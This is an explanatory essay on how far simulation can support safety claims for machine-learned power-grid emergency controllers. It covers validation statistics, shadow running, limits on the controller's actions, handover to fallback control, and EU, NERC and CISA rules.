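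One of the researchers said the field data reinforced what the team had seen in the laboratory. This remark is the closest these tests come to a comparison of simulated and real performance, and it concerns ordinary operation. Sandia does not mention a storm, major fault or restart during the trials. If a site has one extreme event every ten years, a one-day trial has about a 1 in 3,650 chance of including one.

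Advisory use can continue for years at little risk, because operators decide whether to follow each recommendation. The HADREC team took a step toward it by connecting its software to V&R Energy's monitoring tool and testing it on stored control-room data. Huang wants future controllers to detect their own limits and alert operators in advance. Advisory use can reveal missing measurements and obviously bad advice, but it gives much less evidence of the effects of good advice, because operators will mostly accept recommendations they already agree with, and nobody finds out what the rejected ones would have done.

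Suppliers are already keen to sell AI tools for running grids. Idaho National Laboratory's *TAIGR* describes a workshop where many of them acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks. The laboratory has started a voluntary testing programme in response. Engineers could deliberately cause faults on its full-scale test grid, which can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, and compare the results with a simulator's predictions. They could also let a learned controller energise a real line or transformer in a rehearsed restart. A cascade of outages would be much harder to stage, because in real cascades each outage is often far from the one before it.

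## What a safety claim based on simulation can properly say

Nobody can deliberately collapse a national grid to test a controller, so a regulator who required such a test could never approve a new emergency controller, even one that would have prevented half the blackouts of the past 20 years. Defenders of simulation also point out that the laws of electricity hold in every state of the grid, and that a failure in a simulator is worth knowing about even if a success proves little. Their best argument is that engineers already rely on simulators to set relays and load-shedding schemes and to train operators. It is fairer to compare the evidence for a learned controller with the evidence for what it would replace than to hold the controller to a standard that nothing on the grid meets.

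### How far the physics helps

A full AC calculation gives accurate power flows, even in a hurricane, if engineers know which lines are in service and what every plant and customer is doing. But most of the large errors in past simulations came from equipment behavior that the models left out. For example, engineers can't derive from physics alone that an inverter will trip within 10 milliseconds when it calculates a low frequency.

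More and more of this behaviour depends on software. NERC (2026) writes that since 2022 it has analysed numerous events in the eastern and Texan grids in which data centres and other computing loads disconnected, and that planning studies had not predicted these losses. A counter in a backup power supply may determine whether 1,500 MW of demand disconnects, while physics determines how fast the frequency then rises. A developer can therefore reasonably claim that the simulator calculates the flows correctly for a given set of outages, but needs separate evidence about which outages will follow.

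### What a simulated failure is worth

How much engineers learn from a simulated failure depends on how often the simulator gives false alarms. Suppose they think a controller has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the real grid. The simulator shows a failure in 70 per cent of the cases where the real controller would fail, and in 5 per cent of those where it would cope. By Bayes' rule, a simulated failure raises the estimate to 61 per cent, while a simulated success lowers it to about 3 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 30 per cent instead of 5, a simulated failure raises the estimate only to 21 per cent.

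Some simulators give false alarms. The first composite load model and a model of pressure waves in water mains both exaggerated the danger. A developer who retrains the controller after every simulated failure may be preparing it for problems that exist only in the simulator. Simulated failures are still more useful than successes, as long as someone checks whether real equipment would behave that way, which an engineer can do for ten failures but not for a million successes.

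### Is a learned controller worse supported?

A typical load-shedding relay follows a rule such as "if frequency stays below 59.5 hertz for a tenth of a second, open these breakers". An engineer can read the rule and know how the relay should respond to any measurement. Nobody can do that for a neural network with 500 inputs. Even if each input could only be high or low, there would be 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Mathematical tools can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for a range of inputs. Proving that the output would help the grid also requires a model of the grid, so that proof is subject to model discrepancy.

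Even for a simple rule, inspection can verify what a device will do, but not whether that is the right thing to do. Spain's load shedding followed its rule in April 2025 and pushed the voltage higher. The inverters that tripped during the Blue Cut fire also had a simple rule, but they applied it to a wrong frequency measurement. Nobody can work out how thousands of relays will act together in a cascade just by reading their rules.

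Relays have a long record of real use because they act on every line fault. Automatic load shedding acts much more rarely, so the case for it relies more on simulation. Human operators resemble learned controllers in that nobody can read their rules and they practise for emergencies in simulators, but they also have years of experience on the real grid.

| Controller | What inspection can establish | Record on real grids | What depends mostly on simulation |
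|---|---|---|---|
| Line relay | Its response to any measurement | Thousands of faults | How it interacts with other relays in a cascade |
| Automatic load shedding | Its response to any frequency | A few emergencies | How much load to shed, and the effect on voltage |
| Operator | Very little | Daily work and a few emergencies | Practice for cascades and restarts |
| Learned emergency controller | At best, limits on its output | None published | Almost everything |

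The evidence for a learned emergency controller is therefore much weaker than for a line relay and somewhat weaker than for automatic load shedding. It compares better with the evidence for a new hand-designed scheme, which has never acted in a real emergency either. The strength of evidence needed also depends on how much equipment a controller operates. A faulty relay typically affects one line, whereas the HADREC controller could disconnect customers at 258 buses. A conventional program with that much control would need strong evidence too.

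Developers can compare the old and new controllers directly by running both in the same simulator, so that errors affecting both equally cancel out. For example, a conventional scheme might fail in 10 per cent of simulated emergencies and a learned one in 4 per cent. If the simulator leaves out stalled air conditioners, and these would add 5 percentage points to both figures, the learned controller is still 6 points better. But the errors may not be equal, because training tends to remove load shedding that is unnecessary in the simulator. If stalled air conditioners add 12 points to the learned controller's failure rate and 5 to the conventional scheme's, the learned controller fails in 16 per cent of emergencies and the conventional scheme in 15 per cent.

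### Rewriting the claim

Suppose a developer claims that a controller that sheds load after a fault is "proven safe across millions of simulated contingencies". The developer has to drop "proven", for the statistical reasons already given, and replace "safe" with something measurable. The table shows those two changes, then adds the missing information one item at a time. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the complete new claim.

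| Information | Wording, with invented figures |
|---|---|
| Result | In 2 million simulated contingencies, no more than 300 MW of customers lost power beyond those the controller chose to disconnect. |
| Sampling distribution | Of these runs, 1.8 million began with the loss of one or two components, in proportion to our outage records. The other 200,000 were variations on 40 storms. |
| Mechanisms modelled | The simulator includes overloads, voltage, generator swings and stalling motors. It leaves out gas supply, telecommunications, operators and protection inside solar plants. |
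| Validated region | Engineers have checked the simulator with demand between 18,000 and 41,000 MW, at most two lines out and voltage within 5 per cent of nominal. Of the 2 million runs, 1.7 million stayed in that region. |
| Events predicted in advance | With its settings fixed beforehand, the simulator correctly predicted the line trips in 12 of 14 disturbances. None was a cascade. |
| States excluded | The claim does not cover later waves of a cascade, separated islands, lost communications or restoration. |

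A buyer can see from the sampling distribution that the storm evidence consists of 40 separate cases, not 200,000. Even if the simulator were perfect, 40 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7 per cent in new storms. The list of mechanisms lets the buyer compare the simulator with past blackouts and see that the runs provide no evidence about a gas shortage like the one in Texas.

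Even when every quantity is within its usual range, the combination may be new and therefore outside the validated region. Ten quantities that can each be low, medium or high have 59,049 possible combinations. A decade of hourly measurements covers 87,600 hours, but most of them fall into a small number of familiar combinations. A developer should therefore publish the combinations engineers have checked as well as the range for each quantity.

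The simulator was right about 12 of 14 disturbances, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it could still be wrong about as many as 39 per cent of such disturbances. None of the 14 was a cascade, so this record provides little evidence of how well the simulator predicts cascades.

The claim also needs a date and a version number. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline that utilities keep under CIP-010, NERC's standard for tracking changes to grid computers. The utility's change process may then miss the update, and the operators would be relying on tests of a controller they no longer have. Changes to the grid, such as the connection of a large data centre, can also make the claim out of date.

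The longer claim is less impressive, but operators can use it to know when to switch the controller off, and the developer can use it to see which missing evidence would be most valuable.

### Predictions, shadow running and second opinions

Nobody can predict when lightning will strike a line, so what a developer should lodge in advance is the simulator itself. An outside body would keep a copy with all its settings fixed. After a disturbance, it would enter the state of the grid just before the fault, and then the fault, but none of the later trips that engineers impose in a replay study. It could then score what the simulator predicts with the Brier score,

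(p − o)²,

where p is the predicted probability that the outage spreads and o is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In BPA's records, 16 per cent of cascades continued beyond the first wave, so a forecaster who always says 16 per cent would score 0.134 on average. A simulator that cannot beat this figure on similar events is no more useful for this purpose than the historical average.

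Severe events are too rare for one utility to quickly build a good record of how well its simulator predicts them. If 20 utilities each had one such event every five years and shared their results, they would have results from 20 events in five years. Those results would mainly test the modelling methods the utilities have in common, since each has its own relay settings and load data. They would also test the simulators only under the existing controls.

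In shadow running, the new controller receives live measurements and records what it would do, but has no control over the grid. This is an easy way to find missing data, impossible commands and conditions unlike those in training. It cannot show whether the commands would have worked, and the record becomes harder to interpret once a command differs from what was actually done. Suppose that five seconds after a fault the controller issues a command to shed 100 MW, which is not carried out. Voltage keeps falling, so five seconds later it issues a command to shed another 300 MW. The commands in the log total 400 MW, although the first 100 MW might have been enough. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the effect of untried decisions from old records, but only if operators took similar actions in similar conditions.

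Grid operators already use machine learning for a related purpose, decision support. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes systems that give its operators insights and recommendations in real time.

Testing in several simulators can show whether a controller depends on one model's peculiarities. Developers should choose models that differ in the parts engineers are least sure of. For the 1996 outage, for example, a developer could test the controller in both BPA's model and Powertech's and reject any strategy that works in only one. All the simulators may still leave out the same thing. If three simulators each missed 10 per cent of real failures independently, all three would miss only 0.1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of real failures involve something that none of them includes, adding more simulators that also omit it cannot reduce the share of missed failures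 below 5 per cent.

### Staged tests

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, covers the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends testing AI first on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and moving it into live use only after that.

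Conventional equipment may soon face a similar sequence. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, outlines a draft NERC process for inverter-based plants that runs from commissioning tests through monitoring and model validation to periodic retests. It seems reasonable to require at least as much of software that can command many such plants at once.

Tests on live equipment measure the controller's own actions, which no replay or shadow run can do, but nobody will allow a test that could black out a city. So these tests can show that the controller opens the right breaker when a message arrives late, but not what it does after ten lines have tripped.

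### Limiting what the controller can do

Engineers can also limit how much harm a wrong action could cause. Unlike the other methods, this works even if the simulator is wrong. On a grid that can withstand the sudden loss of 1,000 MW of demand, they might allow the controller to disconnect at most 200 MW. A mistake would still affect many customers, but it should not bring down the grid.

The limit has to apply to the total over a period of time as well as to each command. A controller limited to shedding 200 MW per command can still shed 2,400 MW in a minute if it issues a command every five seconds. A separate, simple device should enforce the limit, so that engineers can check the device by inspection and an error in the learned software cannot remove the limit.

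A limit of this kind gives less protection in an emergency, when the grid may no longer be able to withstand the loss of 200 MW in the wrong place. It also limits how much the controller can help. If stopping a voltage collapse takes 740 MW of load shedding, a controller limited to 200 MW can provide only 27 per cent of it. Limiting the controller's actions also can't prevent harm caused by its failure to act, so the conventional relays have to stay in service as a backup.

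### Handing over at the worst moment

The rewritten claim excludes some states, so the controller needs to hand over control when the grid enters one of them. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, and keeping either traditional automation or manual control available. But the grid is most likely to enter an excluded state during an emergency, so the handover adds a sudden change of control to the existing problems.

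A person can often take over control of a reservoir or a slow restoration, but emergency voltage control may allow only five seconds, too short for someone who has not been following events to understand them. CISA warns that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. Chen and colleagues consider advanced displays essential so that people can check the software's results and stay engaged. Such displays would help in an emergency if operators had already been following the controller's decisions.

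A simple fallback rule can take over much faster than a person, but it has to start from whatever state the controller has left the system in. If the controller has spent the day running lines closer to their limits to save money, a rule designed for a grid with larger margins may fail. Developers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which the controller would hand over.

Either kind of handover needs a detector that recognises unfamiliar conditions. It could compare each new measurement with what the simulator predicted a moment before, or check how far current conditions are from those in training. CISA advises operators to compare false positives with the base rate of real positives, and the earlier worked example shows why. About 105 of the year's 105,120 five-minute intervals were extreme. A detector that flagged 99 per cent of the extreme intervals and 1 per cent of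 the ordinary ones would flag about 104 correctly and 1,050 wrongly. Staff would face roughly three needless handovers a day and would soon want to make the detector less sensitive.

Engineers can measure the detector's false-alarm rate in a few weeks of ordinary operation. The share of extreme states it misses is much harder to measure, for the same reason that the simulator is hard to validate in those states. The detector may also lose its inputs, since storms and power cuts can disable its sensors. A sensible design treats missing data as a reason to hand over control.

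The detector has an easier task than the simulator because it only needs to recognise that conditions are unfamiliar, not predict what will happen next. This means it can sometimes act early. In Spain, a detector that watched only transmission voltage would have reacted too late. One that also counted disconnected lines and looked for oscillations could have acted about half an hour earlier, though choosing those signals relies on hindsight.

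Handing over early does little harm if the controller's job is to relieve congestion on ordinary days. But a controller meant to stop voltage collapse would then be off during the emergencies it exists to handle. Its developer has to extend the validated region to cover those emergencies or accept that there is no good evidence for its main use. A compromise is to leave the controller on in unfamiliar conditions but limit its powers, for example by letting it shed load but not open lines.

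### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system counts as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no minimum number of real emergencies that a simulator must have predicted before its results can count as evidence.

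The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk category in May 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft covers a system only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the company using it is a designated critical entity. Tools that only optimise cost or performance are outside the category. A learned load-shedding controller at a large grid company would therefore probably be high-risk, while software that reroutes power to save money might not be, even though either would do the same damage by opening the wrong line.

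Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show how difficult the boundary is.

| Counted as high-risk | Not counted as high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check |
| An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Warning the control centre of a possible outage |
| Predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting electricity demand |

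The two anomaly detectors could be almost the same product. The Commission reasons that the second only adds to the operator's options, but an operator with little time may simply follow its advice. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the draft makes the system's intended purpose the deciding factor. Human involvement does not settle the classification. A stormwater controller that has no effect on drinking water may fall outside this category, even if its mistakes could flood streets.

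These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining counts as a significant change, an exempt learned controller would lose its exemption when it is retrained.

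Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal duties into working procedures. Those standards are still in preparation, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more transparent about how they are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The guidelines are also unfinished. The compliance firm Secure Privacy says the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

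### North American rules and the CISA guidance

NERC's standards become enforceable once FERC approves them (FERC, 2026). Recent work on AI by NERC and FERC mostly concerns its demand for electricity. In July, FERC gave NERC until 31 December to submit standards on the risks from data centres and similar loads (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). NERC and PJM, the largest US grid operator, each filed a proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Better rules for these loads should improve simulators, but they do not set tests for a learned controller.

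NERC does not appear to have a mandatory standard written for machine learning in grid operations. Its general rules, including CIP-010, still apply to the computers that run such software. NERC has also taken part in discussions that are shaping the voluntary testing programme at Idaho National Laboratory. State regulators have also started to look at the subject. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

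The CISA guidance is voluntary, but of all these documents it gives the most practical advice on learned controllers. It advises infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, to know the states in which the system can fail, and to require vendors to disclose signs that the system may act wrongly. It also recommends contracts that let the operator switch AI features off. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for infrastructure. It also advises owners to keep validating AI models in simulated environments before deployment. That is sound for ordinary operation, but for a cascade or a restart, an owner would first have to validate the simulated environment.
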